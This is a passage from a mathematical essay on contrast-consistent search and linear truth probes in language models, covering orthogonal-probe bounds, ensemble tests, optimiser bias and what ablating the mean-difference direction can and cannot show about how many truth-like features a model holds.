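When the clusters are 12 standard deviations apart, a probe can point 77 degrees away from the mean difference and still be right 91% of the time. *Regularized Linear Regression for Binary Classification* (Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi, 2023) gives a more general formula for clusters that are wider in some directions than in others, replacing s with the standard deviation of the probe's scores. It also shows that the mean difference is the best direction when the noise is spherical. In the paper's model, a cruder classifier that keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the mean difference still has a cosine of about 0.8 with the mean difference, so at D = 12s it would make less than one error in a million.

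The formula also covers CCS, if each point in a cluster represents a contrast pair. CCS predicts "Yes" exactly when the "Yes" text scores higher, so the probe effectively classifies the difference between the pair's two activations, with a threshold of zero. Much of what the two texts share, such as their topic, cancels out in this difference, so clusters of pairs can be much better separated than clusters of single statements.

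### How many orthogonal probes one axis allows

Bessel's inequality limits how many orthogonal probes can be accurate at once. If several directions are mutually orthogonal, the squares of their cosines with any other direction add up to at most 1. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions, because the squared components of a unit vector along a full set of orthogonal axes add up to 1, and the probes are some of those axes. If k orthogonal probes all have the same cosine c with the mean difference, then kc² ≤ 1, so c is at most 1/√k.

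For twenty probes, the limit is 1/√20, or 0.224. An accuracy of 91% requires cD/2s to be 1.34, so D must be 12s. One can build such a set by choosing any twenty-dimensional subspace that contains the mean difference and rotating its axes until the mean difference has the same component along each. At that separation, the best single probe, which points along the mean difference, would make about one error in a billion.

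The required separation grows with the square root of the number of probes, k. One probe with 91% accuracy needs a separation of 2.7s, and a hundred orthogonal probes with the same accuracy need 27s. The dimension of the space doesn't matter as long as it is at least k. Such probes are still rare among all directions. In 1,024 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in a trillion has a cosine as large as 0.224 with the mean difference, so CCS would have to find them by training.

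A first probe closely aligned with the mean difference also limits the accuracy of any probe orthogonal to it. At D = 12s, if the first probe's cosine with the mean difference were 0.99, no orthogonal probe could exceed 80% accuracy. Roger's first two rounds reached 92% and 91%. In the spherical model with D = 12s, the first CCS probe would therefore have had a cosine of only about 0.23. CCS would have searched very poorly in that case, because the mean difference estimated from just 100 true and 100 false examples would have a cosine of about 0.94 with the real one.

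The limit loosens quickly when the probes are only nearly orthogonal. Suppose that m unit vectors each have a cosine of at least δ with the mean difference, so that they all lie in a cap around it on the unit sphere, and that their cosines with one another are at most ε. Their sum has a component of at least mδ along the mean difference, so its squared length is at least m²δ². Multiplying out the square shows that the squared length is also at most m + m(m − 1)ε. Putting the two together gives, for ε smaller than δ²,

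m ≤ (1 − ε)/(δ² − ε)

A looser version of this bound, 2(1 − δ²)/(δ² − ε) + 1, allows 23 vectors when δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, while the sharper one allows 12. When ε = 0, the sharper bound equals Bessel's limit, 1/δ². For probes with a cosine of 0.224, it rises from 20 at ε = 0 to 24 at ε = 0.01 and 48 at ε = 0.03. Once ε is larger than δ², the possible number of vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. Roger required exact orthogonality, so Bessel's limit applies to the twenty probes. *Truth Forest* only penalises overlap between its probes, so a large set of them would be weaker evidence of a large separation.

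Noise that is not spherical can produce extra orthogonal probes even when the first probe is perfect. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one hidden quantity S, whose sign is the label, and one irrelevant quantity N. The activation has two coordinates, S + aN and N. If a = 0, a probe on the first coordinate recovers S, and removing that coordinate leaves only N. For any other a, the probe with weights (1, −a) still recovers S exactly, but the orthogonal direction (a, 1) gives aS + (1 + a²)N, which still contains some S. A nonzero a therefore raises the number of probes one can find from one to two, although the label still depends only on S.

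The second probe in this example is weak, agreeing with the label at most 65% of the time, when a = 1. But the number of probes can be much larger in more dimensions. Jin and colleagues ran an eight-dimensional version in which two directions were enough to determine the target. After they stretched the coordinates unevenly, the procedure found eight directions in all 200 stretched systems. When they defined orthogonality by the covariance of the data, it found two every time. Their procedure counts even a faint linear trace of the target, so this result doesn't by itself explain twenty probes with accuracies near 91%, but it does show that the number of successful rounds depends partly on the coordinates.

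### Independent errors and shared errors

The twenty probes in the spherical example are orthogonal, equally accurate and all derived from one axis, but they make different mistakes. Within a cluster, the covariance of two probes' scores is s² times the dot product of their directions, so it is zero for orthogonal probes. Because the scores are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance makes them independent, and one probe misclassifying a true statement doesn't change the probability that another will. Any two of these probes agree on only 84% of statements. Over both clusters together, their scores correlate at 0.64, but only because both depend on whether the statement is true.

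Adding the probes' scores cancels much of the noise. The sum of two probes is 97% accurate, and the sum of five is 99.9% accurate. Each probe has an equal component along the mean difference, so the sum of all twenty points exactly along it and makes one error in a billion.

In Mennen's example, by contrast, adding the probes leaves the accuracy at 91%, because they all measure the same quantity and the errors are in that quantity. Burns's idea that the twenty directions divide statements into true and false in roughly the same way fits Mennen's example much better than the spherical one. Finding many separating hyperplanes therefore doesn't show that they are functionally equivalent.

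Between the two extremes, the accuracy of the sum depends on how strongly the probes' scores correlate within each cluster. If twenty probes are each 91% accurate, and each pair of scores has the same correlation, the results are:

| Correlation within each cluster | Accuracy of the sum of 20 scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9999% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 96.8% |
| 0.9 | 92.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% |

This suggests a simple experiment on Roger's probes, which is to give all twenty the same sign convention, rescale their scores to a common spread, add them, and measure the accuracy of the sum on new texts. An accuracy near 100% would mean the probes' errors were largely independent, and one near 91% would mean they were largely shared.

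### What an ensemble would probably do

Commenters on *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* disagreed in 2023 about such an ensemble, and the question stayed unresolved because nobody in the thread ran it. Roger expected little gain because training with labels should already have found any better combination. This holds in the spherical model, where the sum is the mean difference and a few hundred labelled examples are enough to locate it closely. But the argument only shows that the ensemble should not beat a well-trained labelled probe. The ensemble could still beat the individual CCS probes by a wide margin.

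The argument also suggests a second test, which needs no ensemble. If the twenty probes had independent errors, a labelled probe trained on a few hundred examples should be almost perfect. Roger kept any dataset on which labelled probes reached 90%. Where they stayed near 90% despite plentiful training data, independent errors could not be the explanation. Shared errors would also explain why Roger's first probe was hardly better than the second. If the model internally misclassifies 8% of the statements, even a probe pointing exactly along its truth axis reaches only 92%, and later probes can come close to 92% if the clusters are far enough apart. Shared errors therefore seem to me more likely, though real noise is not spherical and only the experiment would settle it.

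The closest published results come from different set-ups. *Truth Forest* found that probes closer to orthogonal tended to overlap less in the true answers they correctly identified, which suggests that their errors are partly independent. However, stricter orthogonality also made some probes less accurate, which alone would reduce the overlap. *Truth Forest* also adds the probes' directions together, giving later ones less weight, but it uses the sum for steering and doesn't report its classification accuracy.

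*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied correct and incorrect answers in 11 models. Its results support the picture of two clusters. Classifying each answer by the nearer of the two cluster centres worked about as well as a trained probe, and splitting each class into two or three clusters made the results worse. But the separation was small. On TruthfulQA, the probes had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.97, where AUC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random incorrect one. In the spherical model, the best probe's AUC is Φ(D/√2s), so these figures correspond to separations of only 1.2s to 2.7s. At those separations, at most about one orthogonal probe can reach 91% accuracy. Twenty such probes would require much better-separated data, which contrast pairs from Roger's easier datasets might provide.

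Cho and colleagues also found that performance peaked with two to eight dimensions and fell with more. On GPT-2, the AUC fell from 0.76 with three dimensions to 0.62 with 32. They conclude that correctness is not spread across many directions. This is weaker evidence about Roger's probes than it may seem, because their method first chooses the direction that covaries most with the labels, which is essentially the mean difference. Even in the spherical example with twenty independent probes, that first direction would contain all the useful information, and the rest would add only noise.

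The same problem affects a comparison in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), which looks at whether a model is reasoning or recalling a fact. On 400 examples, single directions matched, to four decimal places, a probe with access to all 1,024 dimensions. The paper takes this as evidence against several weakly correlated directions. The match shows that one well-chosen direction is enough for classification, but that is also true in the spherical example, which still has twenty good orthogonal probes with independent errors.

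### Why random probes can reach 75%

Random probes averaged 75% on some of Roger's easier datasets, which is hard to explain with spherical noise. The cosine between a random direction and the mean difference has a distribution close to a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions. Averaging the accuracy formula over these cosines, and keeping the better labelling each time as Burns and colleagues did, gives

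average accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(D/(2s√d))/π

This equals 75% when D = 2s√d. In 1,024 dimensions, the clusters would have to be 64 standard deviations apart. More than 500 orthogonal probes could then each reach 91% accuracy, and the best probe would essentially never make an error. The accuracies of random probes would be spread evenly between 50% and 100%, so about one in six would exceed the 92% that CCS reached on UnifiedQA. Yet Roger reported that CCS and labelled probes did better than expected from lucky random probes.

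A more plausible explanation is that most of the variance lies in a few directions, including the one that separates true from false. Directions with little variance barely affect a probe's score, so a random probe behaves as if the space had far fewer dimensions. With noise in only ten directions, for example, a separation of about 6s is enough for random probes to average 75% accuracy, and the best probe reaches about 99.9%. Twenty orthogonal probes could then differ mainly in their weights on the low-variance directions. Their scores would depend on only about ten directions, so their errors could not all be independent.

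A random probe's average accuracy depends on how much of the variance comes from the split between true and false. On average, the probe picks up the same fraction of that variance as of the variance from noise. If the split accounts for a fraction f of the total variance, the average accuracy is about 1/2 + arcsin(√f)/π, which is 75% when f is one half. The split may well account for close to half of the variance in the contrast pairs used by Burns and colleagues, because the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most was nearly as accurate as CCS.

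For single statements, the truth direction usually accounts for a much smaller share of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured this share for a trained truth direction at one layer. Over nine tasks it ranged from 0.5% to 29% and averaged 7.5%, while the orthogonal direction with the most variance accounted for 27% on average. If the trained direction matched the mean difference, random probes would average at most about 59% accuracy at the average share and 68% at the highest.

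Concentrated variance doesn't help if it is unrelated to the label. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) found that nearly all the variance in GPT-2's final layer lies along one or two directions, yet steering along the eight highest-variance directions changed the model's output five times less than steering along eight random ones. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random probes for distinguishing test prompts from ordinary use stayed close to chance at every layer of six models. The researchers did not choose the better labelling for each probe, so an average near chance would be unremarkable, but the individual results were also tightly concentrated around chance. Roger's 75% is therefore not a general property of language models.

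An average over a few random directions can also mislead. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a representation and tested how well the model could still judge whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, the model sometimes matched its original performance and sometimes did far worse. The full distribution of random-probe accuracies on Roger's datasets would be more informative than the average, because it would show how concentrated the truth-related variance is.

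### Why repeated training finds the same direction

Roger found that CCS runs with different random seeds gave similar directions. This doesn't show that the model has one special truth direction, because a training method can return the same direction every time even when many others are just as accurate.

The clearest case is a probe trained with labels on separable data, which a hyperplane can divide without error. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that infinitely many directions classify the training data perfectly if there are more dimensions than examples. Only some of these directions work well on new data. In 1,024 dimensions, a probe can usually fit even random labels on a few hundred examples, so perfect training accuracy means little.

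Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent nevertheless settles on one of these directions, whatever weights it starts from. The direction is the maximum-margin one, for which the nearest training examples are as far as possible from the hyperplane. The reason is as follows:

1. With the usual logistic loss, larger weights always reduce the loss once every example is on the correct side, so the weights grow without limit.
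2. The starting weights become negligible compared with everything that training has added.
3. An example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as its score moves away from the threshold, so the examples closest to the hyperplane soon determine nearly all of each step.
4. The direction therefore turns towards the one that keeps those closest examples as far away as possible.

This depends on the loss having no finite minimum. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts such losses with those that do have one, where the solution can depend on the starting point. For almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction also shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so ordinary training runs can stop well short of it. Different seeds may then produce similar but not identical probes.

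The direction that the method finds on every run also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Roger's CCS runs used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that an idealised version of Adam maximises a different margin, one that limits the largest single weight instead of the overall length of the weight vector. Suppose the training data are one true statement at (2, 1) and one false statement at (−2, −1). Gradient descent converges to the direction of (2, 1), while Adam converges to that of (1, 1). In 1,024 dimensions, if one coordinate of the true statement were 100 and all the others 1, the two directions would be 70 degrees apart. Both would be reproducible and would classify the training data without error.

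The direction a probe learns also depends on when training stops. In practice, Adam includes a small constant that prevents division by zero. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that with this constant Adam first approaches its own maximum-margin direction, and only much later the one that gradient descent finds. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, the second stage can take exponentially many steps.

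These theorems don't apply directly to CCS, which has no labels, uses a different loss and, in Roger's version, penalises large weights. But they still show that agreement across seeds may come from the training method. A better check would vary the optimiser and the loss as well as the seed, then compare the probes' scores.

### One axis or twenty noisy copies

A single truth axis is sufficient for Roger's central result, because twenty orthogonal probes can all be accurate by partly aligning with it, but this does not show that a single axis is the cause. In the spherical example, one can choose coordinates in which the mean difference has an equal component along each of the first twenty. Each of these coordinates then classifies the statement correctly 91% of the time, with errors independent of the others. Because spherical noise looks the same however the axes are rotated, "one axis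 with a separation of 12s" and "twenty separate truth detectors" describe exactly the same activations, and no statistic computed from them could favour either description.

The ensemble test has the same limitation. Twenty latent variables, such as the opinions of twenty groups of people, could each match the truth 91% of the time with independent errors, and the sum of their probes would then be almost perfectly accurate. If the sum instead stayed at 91%, the probes would be making the same mistakes on the tested statements, but they might still track different variables that differ on other inputs.

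## What removing a direction can and cannot show

Burns's case for a single truth-like feature rests largely on an ablation in which removing one direction, the mean difference, reduced linear probes to guessing. Researchers had removed directions in this way since at least 2016, for example to reduce gender bias in word vectors. Soon after Roger's post, a 2023 theorem showed that removing one direction is enough to reduce linear probes to guessing on any two-valued label, however many features underlie it.

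### Removing one probe after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, wanted to strip a chosen attribute, such as gender, from a model's vectors. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute.
2. Ablate its direction. If u is the classifier's unit direction, this replaces every vector x with x − (u·x)u, so all vectors now get the same score from that classifier.
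3. Train a new classifier on what is left, ablate its direction as well, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors that get a score of zero from its weights, and step 2 moves every vector into it. Each new classifier is orthogonal to all the earlier ones. Recursive CCS is the same procedure with CCS in place of a classifier trained on labels, as Roger pointed out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

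Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word vectors, using the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. They concluded that the gender subspace is spanned by "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions". Roger made the same inference from rounds to features about truth.

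This conclusion is doubtful because of how the words were labelled. They were ranked by gender bias along one direction, the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she", so the label depended on a single linear score. INLP still removed dozens of directions to stop linear classifiers from predicting that label.

The number of dimensions removed also depends heavily on the method. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) removed information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, but a linear classifier could still identify parts of speech better than by guessing. Their own method deleted 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of parts of speech.

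### Removing the mean difference

For a label with two values, the number of directions to remove, one fewer than the number of classes, is one. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) had already proposed removing the difference between the class means in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. They reported that one such projection hides gender from linear classifiers as effectively as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP.

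They traced INLP's inefficiency to its classifier, a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between two classes. Its direction therefore depends mostly on the points in each class nearest the other, whereas the difference between the class means depends on every point. Removing the classifier's direction closes the gap between those nearest points but can leave most of each class well separated.

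INLP had also seemed to improve the word vectors in other ways, such as by reducing some measures of stereotyped association. Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvements by following a single mean projection with random projections, so the improvements came from deleting dimensions in general rather than from finding more gender directions.

Roger applied the mean projection to truth, using normalised activations. CCS and labelled probes trained on the projected activations both scored about 50%, whereas removing the first CCS probe's direction had barely lowered accuracy. Roger took the 50% result to mean that one direction contains all the linearly available information about truth, and Burns took it to suggest that there is functionally one truth-like feature.

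It is easy to prove what this ablation does to the class means. Let μ₁ be the average activation of true statements and μ₀ that of false ones. Write the mean difference as μ₁ − μ₀ = Du, where D is its length and u its direction. Ablation is linear, so it acts on the averages just as it acts on each activation. Afterwards the difference between the averages is

Du − (u·Du)u = Du − Du = 0

The two classes now have the same mean, whatever their shapes and however many latent variables produced them.

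### Why one direction is always enough for two classes

Belrose and colleagues proved that if every class has the same mean, no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant predictor. This holds for any loss that is convex in the predictor's score, such as logistic loss or squared error. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

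The proof is short. Take any linear score w·x + b.

1. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The average loss on true statements is therefore at least the loss of their average score.
2. The same holds for false statements.
3. Because the class means are equal, both average scores are the same number, w·μ + b, where μ is the shared mean.
4. So the probe's overall loss is at least that of a probe that outputs w·μ + b for every statement.

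A labelled probe trained to the optimum after the ablation will therefore give the same output for every input, so its accuracy is 50% when half the statements are true. The same would happen with any two-valued label, such as whether a text mentions an animal or has an even number of letters. Roger's result for labelled probes thus gives no information about how many features the model has.

The argument also applies to the differences within contrast pairs, which CCS effectively classifies. After the normalisation Burns and colleagues use, the class means of these differences are separated only along the mean difference, so the same ablation makes those means equal too.

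Belrose and colleagues also proved the converse, that a linear edit removes all the information linear predictors could use only if it sends the mean difference to zero. INLP can therefore finish only when the directions it has removed together span the mean difference. It finishes in one round if the first probe points along the mean difference, but needs many if each probe captures only a small part of it. The number of rounds thus measures how far trained probes point away from the mean difference.

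The guarantee holds only for the data used to compute the mean difference. He, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe scores at chance on those data by construction, so its score is no evidence about new data. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, therefore used separate data to find the directions, train the probes and test them. LEACE still left almost no linear information about gender or profession in BERT, but in HuBERT, a speech model, it left a substantial amount about the sounds and speakers it was meant to erase. An ablation that works on new texts shows that the mean difference is stable across samples, but not how many features there are.

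### Two features that one ablation removes

The inference to a single feature can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose a model's activation is (a, b), where a and b are latent variables stored on orthogonal axes. The variable a is 1 if the model classifies a statement as true and −1 if not, while b is 1 if most people would call the statement true and −1 if not. Each variable matches the truth 90% of the time, with independent errors.

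| a | b | Share of true statements | Share of false statements | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 1% | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 9% | 9% | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 9% | 9% | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | 1% | 81% | 0 |

The variables a and b disagree on 18% of statements, so a probe for a and a probe for b are not equivalent by Burns's own test, which is whether probes divide statements in the same way. These are also the two variables Burns most wanted to tell apart.

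The average activation is (0.8, 0.8) for true statements and (−0.8, −0.8) for false ones, so the mean difference points along (1, 1). Ablating this direction leaves only the component along (1, −1), which is proportional to a − b. In both classes, a − b is 0 for 82% of statements, 2 for 9% and −2 for 9%. Because the two distributions are identical, this one ablation has removed all information about truth, even though there are two features. No classifier, linear or not, can now do better than chance.

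The ablation has removed what the two variables share and kept their difference, a − b. Whenever a − b is not zero, it determines both values. This happens for the statements on which the model and people disagree. All of these statements can still be identified from the activations, even though no probe can recover the truth from those activations.

The label also becomes readable again once b is known. Among statements with b = 1, a − b is 0 for 90% of the true ones and −2 for 90% of the false ones. Within that group, a − b has an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 over all statements. He and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They used LEACE to erase information about chest tubes, which are strongly associated with a collapsed lung diagnosis, from chest X-ray representations. A classifier for chest tubes then did worse over all patients than a guess based on the diagnosis alone,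 but it could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same happened with all four image models they tested on pairs of facial attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem, and in some experiments they trained each round's classifier only on people in one profession.

One commenter on Roger's post made a similar point with simulated data in which two dimensions each predicted the label. After the mean projection, no linear classifier worked. The commenter suggested that Roger's measurement might reflect linear algebra more than language models. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks but said it was not universal either.

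### Accurate probes that survive the ablation

Roger's reservation was about outliers. A few extreme points can shift a class's mean a long way but hardly affect accuracy, which counts each mistake once, however large. The theorem does not cover accuracy because accuracy is not a convex loss.

For example, suppose that after the ablation 90% of true statements score 1 along some direction and the other 10% score −9. False statements have the opposite scores. Both classes average zero, yet a threshold at zero is 90% accurate. Logistic regression would miss this probe because the heavy penalty on the extreme points exactly cancels the gain from the rest, so its loss is lowest when it outputs a constant. An accurate linear probe can therefore remain even when a labelled probe scores 50% after the ablation.

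Such outliers can arise naturally when there are many latent variables. Suppose twenty variables, each 1 or −1, match the truth 91% of the time with independent errors, and each has its own axis. Ablating the mean difference subtracts the average of all twenty from each coordinate. For a true statement that average is typically about 0.82, so a coordinate ends up near 0.18 if its variable is right and near −1.82 if it is wrong. Each coordinate now averages zero over true statements and over false ones, but its sign still gives the correct label about 83% of the time.

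CCS does not have a convex loss, so the theorem did not guarantee that it would fail after the ablation. Its drop to about 50% is only weak evidence against a structure like this one in Roger's data, because CCS could have missed such a probe. Training a nonlinear classifier after the ablation would be a better check. On the gender data, Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that such a classifier still reached 81.6% after the mean projection, compared with 85.0% after INLP. The mean projection had removed all the linear information about gender but left much of the nonlinear information.

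Roger suggested using something like a median instead of the mean. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already analysed a version of this idea using the Tukey median, which generalises the ordinary median to many dimensions. It is a point chosen to maximise the smallest number of data points that any hyperplane through it leaves on one side. Projecting along the difference between the two classes' Tukey medians guarantees that every linear classifier makes some errors, but the guarantee is weak in high dimensions. With 10,000 points per class and 1,024 dimensions, it guarantees only ten errors. For some datasets, no single projection can do much better. Removing one direction is therefore always enough to defeat linear probes as measured by convex loss, but not always as measured by accuracy. The Tukey median also takes a lot of computation, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues recommend the mean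 in practice.

### Why removing a probe's own direction leaves so much behind

A probe's weights are not the same as the direction along which activations change with its score. Brain researchers recognized this distinction before interpretability researchers did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the weights an extraction filter and the direction of change an activation pattern. They warn that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

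In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal of interest, s, plus interference from the heartbeat, d, and a second sensor records only d. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers s, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor has a large weight because subtracting its reading cancels the interference, even though it records none of the signal.

Removing the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the sum of the two readings, s + 2d. If s and d are independent, one can still partly recover s from this sum. Removing (1, 0), the direction in which the readings change with s, leaves only d.

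In general, to remove everything that correlates with a probe's score, one must ablate Σw rather than w, where w is the probe's weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. After a direction p is ablated, weight along p no longer affects a probe's score, so any new probe's weights v can be taken as orthogonal to p. The covariance between the new score and the old one is vᵀΣw, which is zero for every such v only if p is proportional to Σw. Mennen gave this argument in the comments on Roger's post, and Haufe and colleagues had already derived the same expression for the activation pattern. INLP and recursive CCS both ablate w, which has the same effect only if w and Σw point in the same direction, as they would for every probe if the activations varied equally in all directions.

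Another example from Haufe and colleagues shows how much difference this can make. Two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each class the covariance matrix has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 with a covariance of −0.30. The best probe has weights (1, 2), so it relies twice as heavily on the coordinate in which the class means are equal. If the classes are Gaussian, the accuracies are:

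| Direction removed | Accuracy of the best remaining probe |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| (1, 2), the probe's own weights | 90% |
| (1, 0), the probe's pattern | 50% |

The pattern in this example is the mean difference, and this is no coincidence. The best linear probe for Gaussian classes with the same covariance is the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ_W⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the mean difference and Σ_W the covariance within each class. The total covariance also includes the spread between the classes, so Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ, where π is the fraction of true statements. Multiplying out gives

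Σw = Δ + π(1 − π)(ΔᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δ)Δ

The quantity in brackets is a number, so the whole expression is a multiple of Δ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this identity to explain why the best direction for reading a concept from a language model may not be the best for steering the model.

This resolves a puzzle raised by one of Roger's readers, who asked why logistic regression and CCS do not find the mean difference if it contains all the linear information. Roger answered that a classifier is trained only to sort the data correctly, not to find a direction whose removal would make other classifiers fail. Naowarat and colleagues found the same for gender in BERT. Directions from logistic regression and from LEACE each retained as much information about gender as the full representation. Removing the LEACE direction hid gender almost completely,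 but removing the logistic regression direction left a great deal of information about it.

Ablating the pattern of a single CCS probe would be more informative than ablating its weights. Mennen's example has twenty noisy copies of one variable X, which matches the truth 91% of the time. Ablating the pattern of a probe on the first copy leaves no linear probe with more than about 53% accuracy. In the example with a and b, ablating the pattern of the probe for a leaves the score b − 0.64a, which always has the same sign as b and so is still 90% accurate.

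Removing a direction does not always give such clear results. In the previous section's example, the spherical clusters are 12 standard deviations apart and only one axis separates the classes. Yet after the pattern of one of the twenty tilted probes is removed, the best accuracy is still 76%. Some separation remains because the probe picks up noise, which shifts its pattern slightly away from the mean difference.

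### Two meanings of redundancy

Mennen disputed Roger's claim that "intrinsic redundancy" in the data did not explain the many good CCS directions. Twenty noisy copies of one variable are redundant because any one of them can be used to estimate the variable, but removing the direction of their average removes all the information about it.

Roger replied that there were two kinds of redundancy, and he called the kind the copies have high correlation redundancy. The other kind is high ablation redundancy, where removing any single direction would leave the information intact. He had wanted to argue against the naive view that redundancy makes it hopeless to look for one direction containing all the information.

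Mennen did not accept the second kind as redundancy. If a feature is a linear function of the activation, ablating one direction can always remove it, so if no single direction works, the feature is nonlinear. Mennen's example was the feature x² + y², where x and y are independent coordinates. Removing x leaves y, which is as informative about the feature as x was. But removing x still loses information, because y is not a copy of x and each contributes a different part of the sum.

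Roger defended his use of "redundant" with a dictionary definition, under which something is redundant if one can omit it without loss. He also argued that CCS and logistic regression fail to find the direction that contains all the linear information because truth is nonlinear in a regular way. Mennen answered that this is not a failure of CCS, because nothing in its training rewards finding such a direction.

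Mennen was right about what the ablation can show, though the argument assumed that a good linear probe exists and that the data are not too far from Gaussian. The theorem of Belrose and colleagues needs neither assumption. For a two-valued label, there is always one direction whose removal leaves linear predictors nothing they can use to lower a convex loss. High ablation redundancy in this sense therefore cannot occur, so its absence from Roger's data is not a discovery about truth. Roger's distinction is still useful because correlation redundancy is a property of activations that varies between models, and we can measure it from the correlations between probe scores.

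Neither procedure counts features. The examples with one and with two latent variables give overlapping results:

| Activations | Latent variables | Rounds until linear probes fail | Accuracy after ablating the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty noisy copies of X | 1 | 1 to 20 | 50% |
| a and b on separate axes | 2 | 1 or 2 | 50% |

The number of rounds depends on which of several equally accurate probes training happens to find, so it can differ from the number of latent variables. The twenty copies of the single variable X take one round if the probe averages them all, but twenty if each probe reads a single copy. The two variables a and b take only one round if the probe adds them. That probe is 90% accurate, the same as a probe for either one alone, but removing its direction leaves nothing for a second round to find.

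## When equally accurate probes track different things

Two probes track different things if they give the same labels on one set of texts but different labels on another. Such a pair is better evidence of separate truth-like features than any number of orthogonal directions. Researchers have found several such pairs since 2023 but disagree about what they imply, because a model could have one direction that works on every set of texts even if most trained probes miss it.

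### A character's opinion in place of the truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS objective does not itself limit how many features can satisfy it. Burns had hoped that only a few would. A probe can follow any rule that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, by returning p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the other. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the CCS loss is zero, even though the probe's answers depend only on which group the question is in.

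A second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions reverses the probe's answers to those questions. The loss stays the same if its confidence term treats probabilities near one and near zero alike. So for any probe and any labelling of the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that produces that labelling.

These probes need not be linear, so CCS might be unable to find them. Farquhar and colleagues turned to experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained 50 CCS probes with different random starting weights on contrast pairs made from film reviews, with one text in each pair ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". They then added "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. Accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50%, and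 a substantial number of the probes sorted the pairs by the added word with 100% accuracy.

One reader of a blog post about the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues could not see how this was possible, since both texts in a pair end in the same word but the loss requires them to have opposite scores. The explanation that emerged in the discussion is that the activations also represent a combination of the label and the last word. Let ℓ be 1 for a text labelled "positive" and −1 for one labelled "negative", and let b be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If some direction represents the product ℓb, the positive and negative texts score 1 and −1 in a Banana pair, and −1 and 1 in a Shed pair. The scores in each pair are opposite, as the loss requires, and the final answer depends only on b.

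Truth has the same form. If a is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, the labelled text is true when ℓa = 1. The loss is the same for ℓa and ℓb, so which one CCS finds depends on which is more prominent in the activations.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen verdict from her on the review. CCS now predicted Alice's verdict instead of the review's sentiment. A probe trained with labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations contained information about both. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only be detecting whether the label repeats the word Alice used, which would not require the model to represent anybody's opinion.

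Their next experiment is harder to explain that way. In the prompt's examples, Alice identified the topic of each text correctly unless it was a company, in which case she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. The researchers then tested the probes on a new text that Alice had said nothing about. For companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. On the other topics, the probes performed fairly well. The probes were trained on the same data with the same loss and differed only in their starting weights. A test set without companies would have made them look equivalent. However, the probes split this way in only one of the three models. On T5-FLAN-XXL they stayed accurate for companies too, and on the older T5-11B they mostly learned to tell companies from everything else.

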